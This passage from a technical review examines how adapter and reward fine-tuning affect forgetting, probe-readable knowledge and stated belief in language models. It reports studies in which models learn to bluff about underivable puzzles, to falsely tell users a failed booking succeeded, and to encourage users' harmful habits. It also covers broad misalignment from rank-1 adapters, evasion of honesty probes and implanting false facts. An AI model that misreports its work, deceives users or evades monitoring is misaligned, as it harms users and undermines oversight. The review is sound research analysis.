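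These results only weakly support Verma's explanation of the damage to Qwen3-14B. GRPO multiplies the push on an unused token by the advantage, which can be positive or negative, so the pushes should largely cancel. Where forgetting occurs also depends on the data. When Han and colleagues trained models on English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar words, freezing the head made little difference, while freezing the MLP layers made a much larger one.

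### Deleting a few weights

In reinforcement learning, the clearest evidence against counting parameters comes from a method that can only delete. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, froze every pretrained weight W and gave each weight in one matrix per layer a trainable score G. During training, the layer uses

$$\widetilde{W}=W\odot\sigma(\alpha G)$$

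where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and σ squeezes each score into a number between 0 and 1. The constant α grows during training, so these numbers move towards exactly 0 or 1. In the finished model, weights with positive scores keep their original values and the rest become zero.

Llama models trained with GRPO on grade-school maths by deleting weights lost less than 0.05% of their weights. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 83.6% accuracy with deletion, compared with 83.2% with full fine-tuning. The smallest model reached 54.4% with deletion, compared with 60.5% with full fine-tuning.

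They then tested the models on six benchmarks of general ability.

| Method | KL divergence on the new task | Change in old-task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | at most 0.05 | within 1 of the base model |
| Full fine-tuning | up to 1.5 | down 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Low-rank adapters and random sparse edits | 0.4 to 1.3 | down by up to 5.4 |

The random sparse edits are the most informative comparison. One version trained a randomly chosen 0.05% of the weights. It changed about as many weights as deletion did but caused much more forgetting. Lu and colleagues conclude that the small number of edits does not explain why deletion causes so little forgetting.

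The low-rank adapters forgot more than deletion did, even though they had far fewer trainable parameters. The adapters had between 3 and 10 million, while deletion trains a score for every weight it might remove, or about 1.9 billion scores in the largest Llama model.

The comparison may have been unfair to these adapters. They used a learning rate 100 times that of full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines found that about 10 times was best. If the rate was too high, a lower one might have caused less forgetting, but Lu and colleagues apparently varied the rate only for full fine-tuning and deletion. The small KL divergence under deletion fits *RL's Razor*, but the other methods fit less well. An adapter or sparse-edit method lost 5.4 points with a divergence of no more than 1.3, while full fine-tuning reached a divergence of 1.5 and never lost more than 3.1 points.

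### Adapters of the same size

Adapters with the same number of trainable parameters can also cause very different amounts of forgetting. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five other methods at roughly matched sizes. They used only supervised training, chose a learning rate for each method, and trained with three seeds. Each method kept a large frozen matrix in every layer it adapted.

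LoRA forgot the least of the adapters compared in 9 of 12 settings: four of the six maths settings, both coding settings, and three of the four in which an image generator learned to draw a particular cat. The main comparison didn't include a fully fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that adapters forget less than full fine-tuning.

Such rankings are fragile, as one exception shows. For the smallest Qwen adapters on maths, LoRA's best development score came at a high learning rate, and at that rate it forgot the most of the six methods. Few published comparisons guard against this. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed 64 papers on adapters and found only seven in which each method's learning rate was clearly chosen from at least three values using separate validation data.

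PiSSA, which moves the directions with the largest singular values in each pretrained matrix into the adapter, often caused the most forgetting. Training Llama to code raised its loss on general text by 0.043 nats with PiSSA and 0.011 with LoRA. PiSSA did better than LoRA on one coding test and slightly worse on the other, so extra learning doesn't clearly explain the extra forgetting.

To find where the forgetting came from, the researchers put some of the pretrained directions back into the trained models. For all six methods, restoring the largest directions reduced forgetting more than restoring the medium or small ones. With LoRA, restoring the largest directions also lowered maths accuracy, by only 1 percentage point for Qwen but by 27 for Llama, so in Llama changes to the same directions produced both the new skill and much of the forgetting.

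### Adapters for tool use

Agents often have to learn a set of tools, and adapters have sometimes failed to protect general abilities during this training. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) taught two small models to plan tasks with 23 industrial tools, including some that list a machine's sensors or possible faults. They froze the base weights, stored them in 8 bits, and trained adapters on about 1,700 examples by supervised learning. The models had to remember the tools because their prompts no longer described them.

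The adapters learned the tools well. On a measure of whether each plan used the right tools, the best Gemma model scored 0.65, while the same model without training scored 0.47 even with all the tools described in its prompt. But after training, both models did worse on 100 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and common sense.

| Model | Adapter rank | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept (%) |
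|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 84 | 69 | 82 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 75 | 46 | 61 |

The last column overstates how much the models retained, because a model that guesses among four answers gets about 25%. Qwen kept only 42% of its advantage over guessing, and Gemma kept 71% to 75%. Storing the weights in 8 bits didn't cause the loss, since the untrained Gemma scored 87% in that format.

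Shemla and colleagues recommend the smaller Gemma adapter when general reasoning matters. Their evidence is weak, because scores at the two adapter ranks differ by only two questions and most results come from a single training run. They suggest that Qwen lost more because its adapter made up a larger share of the model, but the two models also differ in design and pretraining.

The study didn't include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether that would have caused more forgetting. It also didn't train the models with a reward. Training them on their own attempts might have caused less forgetting, but without tool descriptions the untrained Gemma never chose a correct tool, so a reward for correct plans would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

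It does show that freezing the base weights does not guarantee that a model keeps its general abilities while the adapter is on. VLM2VLA's adapter, by contrast, preserved most of its base model's general abilities. Some of the lost points may reflect a new tendency to write plans rather than missing knowledge. Switching the adapter off would restore the original scores, but the model would lose what it learned about its tools.

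## Stored knowledge and expressed belief under frozen weights

Switching an adapter off restores the base model, but a deployed agent runs with its adapter on. A tempting argument for frozen weights overlooks this:

1. The agent's knowledge is in the base weights.
2. Training does not change the base weights.
3. So the agent's knowledge does not change.
4. So the agent's beliefs do not change.

The first three steps hold if "knowledge" means stored knowledge, which a developer can recover from the base weights by removing the adapter. The fourth step fails because the agent's answer depends on the base weights, the adapter and the input.

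"Belief" could refer to at least four things. Suppose a coding agent has just run its tests, and one failed.

| Level | What it means here | How a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the base weights | The base model can read the test log correctly | Remove the adapter and ask |
| Represented while running | The adapted model's activations differ depending on whether a test failed | Fit a probe |
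| Said | The agent writes "one test failed" or "all tests passed" | Compare the message with the log |
| Acted on | The agent fixes the bug or submits the patch anyway | Watch what it does |

The base weights contain the ability to work out that this test failed, but they can't contain the fact itself, since the log is new. Freezing the weights preserves that ability at the first level but guarantees nothing about the other three levels.

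### A rank-one example

Suppose the agent has to judge the statement "a test failed", which is true. Just before the output layer, its activation h has two entries. The first is 2 if a test failed and −2 if none did. The second is 1 if the context suggests that answering yes to "did everything pass?" earns a reward, and 0 otherwise. Here both the failure and the hint of reward are present, so h = (2, 1). A frozen matrix W turns h into one score for "true" and one for "false":

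$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wh=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

"True" leads by 2, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Reward training then adds a rank-1 adapter with α = 1, A = (0, 1) and B equal to the column (−2.5, 2.5):

$$W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-2.5\\-0.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+BA)h=\begin{pmatrix}-1.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The adapter has subtracted 5 from the lead, so "True" now trails by 3 and its probability is 0.05. When the question is asked neutrally, with no hint of reward in the context, the second entry of h is 0 and the adapter has no effect, so the probability of "True" is still 0.88.

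The activation h is the same as before training, so a probe that reads its first entry still finds 2. The distorted scores also still depend on whether a test failed. If no test had failed, "true" would trail "false" by 7 instead of 3. The agent would answer "false" either way, but someone who knew about the offset could tell the two cases apart from the scores.

An adapter in an earlier layer can also change what later layers receive. Suppose an earlier frozen layer copies the evidence from the log and the hint of reward into h, so its matrix is the identity. An adapter there with A = (0, 1) and B = (−5, 0) changes h to (−3, 1). The output probability is 0.05 again, but every later layer also receives −3. If one of those layers affects whether the agent looks for a bug, its output will also reflect the false value, although its own weights are frozen. A probe fitted before training would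 indicate that no test failed. A new probe could still recover the truth by adding five times the second entry to the first.

With A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0), the early adapter cancels the copy of the evidence. The first entry of h is then always 0, and no probe on h can detect whether a test failed.

| Adapter | Probability of "true" | Probe fitted before training | New probe on h |
|---|---|---|---|
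| None | 0.88 | Reads "failed" | Can recover the fact |
| Late, subtracts 5 | 0.05 | Reads "failed" | Can recover the fact |
| Early, subtracts 5 | 0.05 | Reads "none failed" | Can recover the fact |
| Early, cancels the evidence | 0.50 | Reads nothing | Cannot recover the fact |

Removing the adapter restores 0.88 in every case. In a real transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, and the same fact is often stored in several places, so a single rank-1 change would rarely erase the fact. However, real adapters usually cover every layer, and even small ones can change a model's whole persona.

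AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, found something close to the late adapter in a real model. They asked language models whether political claims were true, varying only the job of the person who posted the claim. In OLMo-2 32B, probes distinguished lower-status jobs from higher-status ones almost perfectly at every stage of training. But attributing a claim to a line cook shifted the base model towards "true" and the trained model towards "false".

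To test what caused this, the researchers shifted the model's activations along a single direction, the average difference in activations between the two kinds of job. A shift of the natural size reproduced most or all of the effect of changing the job, both before and after training. The trained model therefore represented the same distinction between jobs as the base model but used it differently, which is the kind of change a rank-1 adapter could make.

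The effect is very small, a total shift of less than one percentage point. It also appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward training, and AlDahoul and Zaki do not describe any weights as frozen. Their result shows that the pattern occurs, but not that reward causes it.

### A reward that pays for bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how reward can make a model stop reporting what it has worked out. In their main task, a logic puzzle, the model receives facts and rules and has to say whether a goal follows from them. If the goal doesn't follow, the honest answer is UNDERIVABLE, with a list of everything that does follow. A program checks the list and gives a reward of r if it is right and nothing if it is wrong.

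The answer DERIVABLE earns a reward of b even without a valid proof, so it always earns b as a bluff on a puzzle whose goal doesn't follow. Bottman and Oblomkov chose this rule to imitate code review. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so the answer "correct" also earns a test-based reward on any buggy program that passes the tests.

Suppose a fraction p of the model's lists pass the check. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. On these puzzles, GRPO therefore favours honesty when

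$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

In the main model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, p was 0.77 before reinforcement learning. If a correct list earns a reward of 1, honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the bluff earns less than 0.77.

They tested this threshold in seven conditions, including four versions of the puzzle, two models that reviewed code, and a maths task where "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward. They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, it gave the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

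When the ratio was below 1, a run could still recover if the model learned to write better lists quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to 6–48% in four runs, then recovered to 68–85%. In four control runs, the honest answer was rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better lists did not increase the reward in these runs, and all four collapsed.

The simple threshold leaves out the puzzles on which DERIVABLE is correct. Rewarding that answer there also makes the model more likely to give it on other puzzles, so at first honesty rises only if the ratio exceeds 1 + κ, where κ measures this effect. The effect fades as the model settles on its answers to the puzzles where DERIVABLE is correct. One code model trained at a ratio of 1.25 almost stopped reporting bugs before it began to recover. Rewarding honesty too much also causes errors. At a ratio of 3, both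 code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote anything. The probe told derivable puzzles from underivable ones with 99% accuracy. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. It still gave derivable puzzles higher scores. If we pick one puzzle of each kind at random, the derivable one scores higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. (This chance is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.)

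In the collapsed models, though, the average score for underivable puzzles had moved above zero, the probe's cutoff for "derivable". These averages ranged from +2 to +13, compared with −9 to −18 in models that ended honest. With its original cutoff, the probe therefore classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Derivable puzzles in the collapsed models still scored higher, averaging between +22 and +27. In the rank-one example, the scores of −3 and −7 likewise keep their order but fall on the same side of zero.

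Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model still represents the truth but its answers no longer reflect it. The order of the scores supports this, but the shift is harder to interpret. They fitted the probe to a model that nearly always answered correctly, so whether a puzzle was derivable almost always matched the answer the model was about to give, and the probe may read a mixture of the two. The shift could then reflect the change in the planned answer, and the remaining gap could reflect a surviving representation of the truth. The representation of the truth may also have moved partway towards the rewarded answer.

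### What carries over to frozen weights

Bottman and Oblomkov trained all the weights, so their experiment doesn't show what an adapter would do, but some of the reasoning still applies. Whether pr exceeds b depends only on the payoffs and the model's success rate, so the answer should be the same for any trainable part that can change the verdict. To first order, an update on one puzzle changes the verdict's score on that puzzle by the strength of the push times the squared length of the gradient, which can't be negative whichever weights the developer trains.

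The pull κ is different because it depends on how much the gradients from different puzzles overlap. Restricting the trainable weights changes that overlap, so a developer who trains an adapter would have to measure κ again to predict the early dip or the point at which the reward for honesty becomes too large.

The probe reads layer 27, so whether it would keep working depends on where the adapters are. If all the trainable matrices were in later layers, training would not change the layer 27 activations for a given prompt, and the probe would remain 99% accurate however often the model bluffed. With adapters in every layer, this is not guaranteed. Full training preserved the order of the scores, so adapter training plausibly would too, but the early adapters above show how a small change could disrupt it.

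### The limits of probes

Other probe evidence suggests that reward training can change a model's answers more than its internal record of the problem. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 published checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model from a single run of reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. They trained probes to detect arithmetic mistakes planted in worked solutions. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend, while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

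They also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but did hardly better than chance at the intermediate steps. So most of the change the probes could detect was in how the model produced its answer.

This is modest evidence. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of reward training, so the study can't show what changed before then. The model's behaviour also changed little over the period studied, so large internal changes would have been surprising. Bangera and Gupta do not describe freezing any weights.

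They also fitted new probes at each checkpoint. A new probe can succeed even if the model now stores the same information in a different direction, as with the early adapter that subtracts 5. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study by Nabi in which GRPO rotated such a direction without changing the accuracy of refitted probes. A probe fixed before training is a stricter test because frozen later layers, like the probe, still read the information from its original direction.

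Bangera and Gupta acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The text of a logic puzzle already determines whether the goal follows, so in a weak sense the answer is present in the prompt. A successful linear probe also shows that the network has put the answer into a form that is easy to read, but later layers may still not use it.

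To find out whether a model's activations affect its answer, a researcher has to change them and see whether the answer changes, as AlDahoul and Zaki did with job status. Bottman and Oblomkov only read the activations of their trained models. If pushing a collapsed model's activations towards "underivable" made it give the honest answer, that would be much better evidence that the truth could still affect what it says.

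A probe may also stop working if training uses its score. For example, a developer might penalize the model whenever the probe indicates that the model knows its answer is false. The model could earn a higher reward by becoming honest, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects this knowledge. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Fel and colleagues found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when training uses its score, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. This is another use for a stop-gradient, although reward can still reinforce any change that happens to evade the probe.

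### Reasoning that defends the rewarded answer

The logic-puzzle models could keep a correct internal reading and still give the wrong answer. An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), suggests that the damage can also affect a model's stated reasons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

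In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as gambling and drinking. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their profiles and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else ordinary advice.

Williams and colleagues then let a trained therapy model reason in a private scratchpad, which it had not had during training. In its reasoning, the model almost always defended the rewarded advice, usually by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of justifying conclusions they already favour.

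Only some of their examples involve a misreading. In one booking conversation, the trained model's scratchpad planned a helpful reply that would not mention the error, so the model had evidently detected the error and left it out of the message. When the scratchpad itself misdescribes the situation, a reader has no correct statement to find, and the model writes its answer with the mistaken description in its context.

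This part of the study is a qualitative analysis of selected transcripts. Williams and colleagues also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so a distorted scratchpad doesn't establish that the model also misread the user's situation internally. A probe for the user's situation could have helped distinguish an internal misreading from a distortion only in the written reasoning.

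The study also can't serve as evidence about frozen weights, because Williams and colleagues don't specify in the main text or the table of training settings whether they trained adapters or the whole model.

### When actions stop revealing beliefs

We often infer what people believe from what they do, and reward training can make this inference unreliable in an agent. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small language models from scratch on simple games so that they would know the correct belief exactly. In one game, a key normally opens a chest on 80% of attempts. In 5% of chests the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

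$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^{k}}$$

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The models learned from games in which the player reached for the hammer with exactly these probabilities, and they came very close, at 22% and 56%. Reinforcement learning then changed the figures to 10% and 77%.

Both changes improved the agent's choices, because the hammer is the better bet only when the probability is above about 44%. But if its choices were still read as estimates, the agent would now seem too sure that the lock was fine after one failure and too sure that it had changed after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues point out that training rewards good choices, not calibrated beliefs. They didn't look for a separate internal estimate, so it could have stayed near 21% and 57% or moved with the choices.

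An agent can also write its belief down and then act against it. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using three vision-language models on games and simulated household tasks that require the agent to gather evidence before answering. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting two cups without finding it, an agent might write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then immediately answer cup 4.

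The prompt included an instruction to wait until the evidence identified the answer. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line still named several answers, the untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

Sin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, so the base weights stayed frozen. During training, the simulator calculated the exact probability of each answer given what the agent had seen. They scored the agent's next action against what a player using those probabilities would do. In the cups game, lifting another cup scored 0 and guessing scored −7.42, whether or not the guess was right. The reward did not depend on the agent's stated belief, although each update also trained the text in which the agent stated it.

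After training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, and their accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and task set. Training adapters with GRPO lowered average accuracy by 1 point. Its reward was based on whether the final answer was correct, so a lucky guess received the same reward as an answer based on evidence.

The main change was that the agents acted on the beliefs they had written. Those beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. On the games used for training, the share of turns on which the agent listed exactly the right possibilities rose from 48% to 60% for one model but fell from 47% to 41% and from 48% to 46% for the other two.

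The stated beliefs did become more cautious. In situations that both the trained and untrained agents reached, the trained agents less often named a single answer too early. On the tabletop games, which include the cups, Sin and colleagues estimate that acting on the stated belief accounts for 53% to 83% of the drop in premature answers, and that the added caution in the stated beliefs accounts for the rest.

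Teaching an agent to state better beliefs is not enough to make it act on them. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its stated beliefs did no better on the training games than it had without training, and it did worse on the other two sets of tasks. Adding a reward for stated beliefs to the reward for actions raised the share of exactly right statements on the training games from 39% to 57%, but accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 35.9%.

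An agent that acts on its stated beliefs also acts on them when they are wrong. The trained agents sometimes gathered enough evidence, misread it, and confidently gave the wrong answer. These cases rose from about 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%.

Here reward training through an adapter brought action closer to stated belief, but the reward was unusually well designed for that purpose. Since this happened without any change to the base weights, training an adapter with a different reward could presumably move action further from stated belief, also without changing them. A developer who checked only the base weights would see no difference between the two outcomes.

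### Is a belief that guides nothing still a belief?

If a probe finds a true fact inside a model that never states it or acts on it, there are good reasons both for and against saying the model still believes that fact. The answer depends partly on what we mean by "believe".

One argument that the agent keeps its belief compares it to a person who hides what they think. A witness under threat may repeat a false story for years and still believe the true one. We say the witness still believes it because they would tell the true story if the threat went away. Similarly, the agent with the late adapter in the rank-one example answers correctly again, without further training, once the hint of reward is gone. On this view, the reward has affected when the agent reports its belief but not the belief itself, so "bluffing" is the right word for what the collapsed models do.

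The argument for saying no is that we count the truth as the witness's belief because it guides so much else the witness does, such as keeping the false story consistent or avoiding people who know better. A representation that guides nothing is more like a note that an outsider can read but the agent never consults. The text of the logic puzzle also determines the right answer, but we wouldn't say that the text believes it.

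Recovering the honest answer by removing the adapter doesn't show that the adapted agent still holds the belief, because removing the adapter changes the agent as well as its situation. The base model's answer is evidence about the base model, and the adapted agent might never give that answer under any circumstances. The witness's case is different because the witness remains the same person when the threat is removed.

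The useful test is therefore to leave the adapter on and change the context. In the rank-one example, the agent passes if its adapter subtracts 5 only when the context contains a hint of reward. If the adapter subtracted 5 from every answer, no change of context would restore the right answer. It would then be misleading to say that the agent still believed a test had failed, even though a probe could read that fact.

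Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models fall between these cases, since their experiments don't show whether the truth still affects anything the models do. One test would be to ask a collapsed model to list everything that follows from the rules, without asking for a verdict or rewarding DERIVABLE. If it left the goal off its lists for underivable puzzles, it would still be using the distinction that the probe detects. If it added the goal to every list, it would be bluffing in its reasoning as well as its verdicts.

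## How far a small adapter can change a model

The adapter in the rank-one example reversed the answer to a single question. An adapter of the same size can change a model's answers in almost every conversation, because the size of an update doesn't determine how many inputs it affects.

Suppose a layer's input has two entries. The first is 1 whenever a user asks for help, and the second is 1 only if the request involves code. A developer trains a rank-1 adapter on coding requests, so every training input is (1, 1). The adapter fits the data if A maps that input to 1. Both A = (0, 1) and A = (1, 0) do this, but the first changes only the answers to coding requests, while the second changes the answer to every request. If A started at (0, 0) and B stayed fixed, gradient descent would end at A = (0.5, 0.5), and requests unrelated to code would get half the change that coding requests get.

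### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. When training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

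Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They trained the adapter with supervised learning on plainly harmful text, such as bad medical advice, and kept the base weights frozen.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on bad answers for each of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization). They used supervised training on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Misbehaviour carried over more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For example, a model that had learned to tutor badly about medicine would be more likely to tutor badly about finance than to summarize a medical text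 badly.

The damage was also easy to undo. Further training on good answers from almost any single combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

### The lowest rank had the broadest effect

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that larger adapters changed the behavior of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model less than smaller ones did. They froze the model's weights and trained adapters of four ranks on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, again with supervised training. They then collected 800 answers per rank to eight open-ended questions and had a judge model score them.

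| Rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The prose column matters because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which lowers the overall misalignment rate without making them better behaved. Misalignment fell as rank increased on both measures. Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters showed no peak at rank 1, and their rates stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

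Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on the same code produced almost no broad misalignment. In the main comparison, the fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a rank-32 adapter, and the difference held across four training runs of each kind. The rank experiment used only one run per rank. The gap between ranks 1 and 64 is too large for the sampling of answers to explain, but a second run at each rank could give a different curve.

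The size of the updates may also be a problem. Drake and Eberstadt used a version of LoRA that divides α by the square root of the rank, so unless they lowered α as the rank rose, the early updates were larger at higher ranks. A better test would compare adapters that had learned the coding task equally well.

### A tight budget and an existing direction

Drake and Eberstadt think a small adapter makes a model write insecure code by making it act more like a malicious character in general. Writing insecure code without affecting other behavior may require a more detailed change than a rank-1 adapter can make. But if the model already has an internal direction for a malicious character, the adapter can push activations along that direction, which makes insecure code more likely, along with everything else such a character would say. A larger adapter can learn the narrow skill itself, so it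 doesn't need to rely on that direction.

To look for such a direction, they took the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Several results fit their explanation:

- The direction also separated the two kinds of answer in the base model, with an AUROC of about 0.89, so it existed before the fine-tuning.
- The cosine between this direction and the overall shift in activations was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. (A random direction gives about 0.)
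- Removing the direction while training a rank-32 adapter cut misalignment in prose answers to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still learned to write some insecure code.

They also tested whether any small change would have the same effect. During full fine-tuning, they added a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values. Even at the strongest penalty, which stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, misalignment reached only about 1%. Keeping an update small is therefore not enough to make its effects broad, at least in this model.

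One piece of evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Moving activations along the direction lowered the loss on insecure code, as the explanation requires, but it also lowered the loss on secure code about 70% as much, even though adapters trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned.

Other results show that models can become misaligned without a tight limit on trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, and about 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Earlier work that Drake and Eberstadt cite found that full fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligned GPT-4o. They respond that misalignment can arise in two ways. If the training task is already close to general misbehaviour, as bad medical advice may be, learning it produces general misbehaviour directly, at any adapter rank.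 If the task is far from general misbehaviour, only a model with few trainable parameters learns general misbehaviour as a shortcut.

This reply makes the theory hard to refute. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code, and they can't measure it in GPT-4o. Without an independent measure, they can always classify a task that spreads under full fine-tuning as "close". Gemma-2-27B doesn't fit the theory neatly either. It learned to write about twice as much insecure code as a control, but its misalignment rate rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

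The smaller Qwen models are a better test because a rank-1 adapter also gives them few parameters to train. Drake and Eberstadt found that moving the 7-billion-parameter model along its malicious direction didn't lower the loss on insecure code, so that direction offered no shortcut. This supports the theory, but they already knew which models had misbehaved. It would be more convincing to measure this in new models first, then predict which of them will have a peak in misbehavior at rank 1. If a model with a strong shortcut behaved well at rank 1, or one with no shortcut behaved badly, that would be evidence against the theory.

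Removing the malicious direction does not always reduce misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from that direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Training seems to have compensated for the push, so the model moved further in the malicious direction once the push was removed.

### Implanting false facts

Adapters can change what a model treats as true as well as how it behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a false claim for granted. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture to predict the next token. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, usually of rank 64.

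One of the 24 claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would use these claims without prompting, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually did, except with the most absurd claims. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and asking it to reason from first principles weakened its belief only slightly. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B.

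The change also reached the models' internal activations. Slocum and colleagues fitted new probes to the trained model's activations on ordinary true and false statements, and these probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The order of the probe scores was therefore reversed, whereas in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles it stayed correct in models that had learned to bluff. Removing the adapter would still restore the correct temperature.

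The effect depended on how plausible the claim was. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. It caught most of them, but missed three of the five invented events dated before the end of the model's training data and all of those dated after.

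Rank mattered much less than the amount of training. After one pass through the documents, a rank-1 adapter implanted beliefs much less successfully than a rank-64 adapter, but after ten passes the rank-1 adapter worked well.

Even a well-learned fact may not affect what an agent does. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes implanting facts in open models with rank-32 adapters. The models often recalled a fact when asked about it directly but ignored it during a task. Training on documents about situations closer to the task helped. As a side effect of the training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ran past the end of its answer into gibberish in 2% to 10% of responses.

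### Redirecting knowledge and adding it

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports much less success with adapters. Kuaishou trained Qwen3-8B to play characters from a novel. In supervised training with LoRA, the model easily learned the dialogue format and character profiles but barely learned facts about the fictional world. Raising the learning rate helped it learn more facts but caused obvious overfitting, so Kuaishou trained all the weights instead. The report gives no scores for this comparison.

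Lack of space is an unlikely explanation. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits of random data per trainable parameter. By that estimate, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 10 megabytes, enough for the text of several long novels. With the same number of parameters, adapters on the MLP layers held at least 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers, so a poor choice of layers could have hindered the Kuaishou adapter.

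The training data probably matter more. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents about a single claim, and belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. The role-playing dialogues had to convey a whole world, so any one fact may have come up only a few times.

Other supervised studies show that adapters can learn new facts:

- *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on newer text and tested it on questions about events. Adapters of the lowest ranks did slightly worse than full training, while those of higher rank matched or slightly beat it.
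- *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) taught models links between places taken from OpenStreetMap, a public online map, with the names disguised so that prior knowledge would help less. Low-rank adapters learned fewer facts and kept more general ability. High-rank adapters learned more facts than full fine-tuning but did more damage elsewhere.
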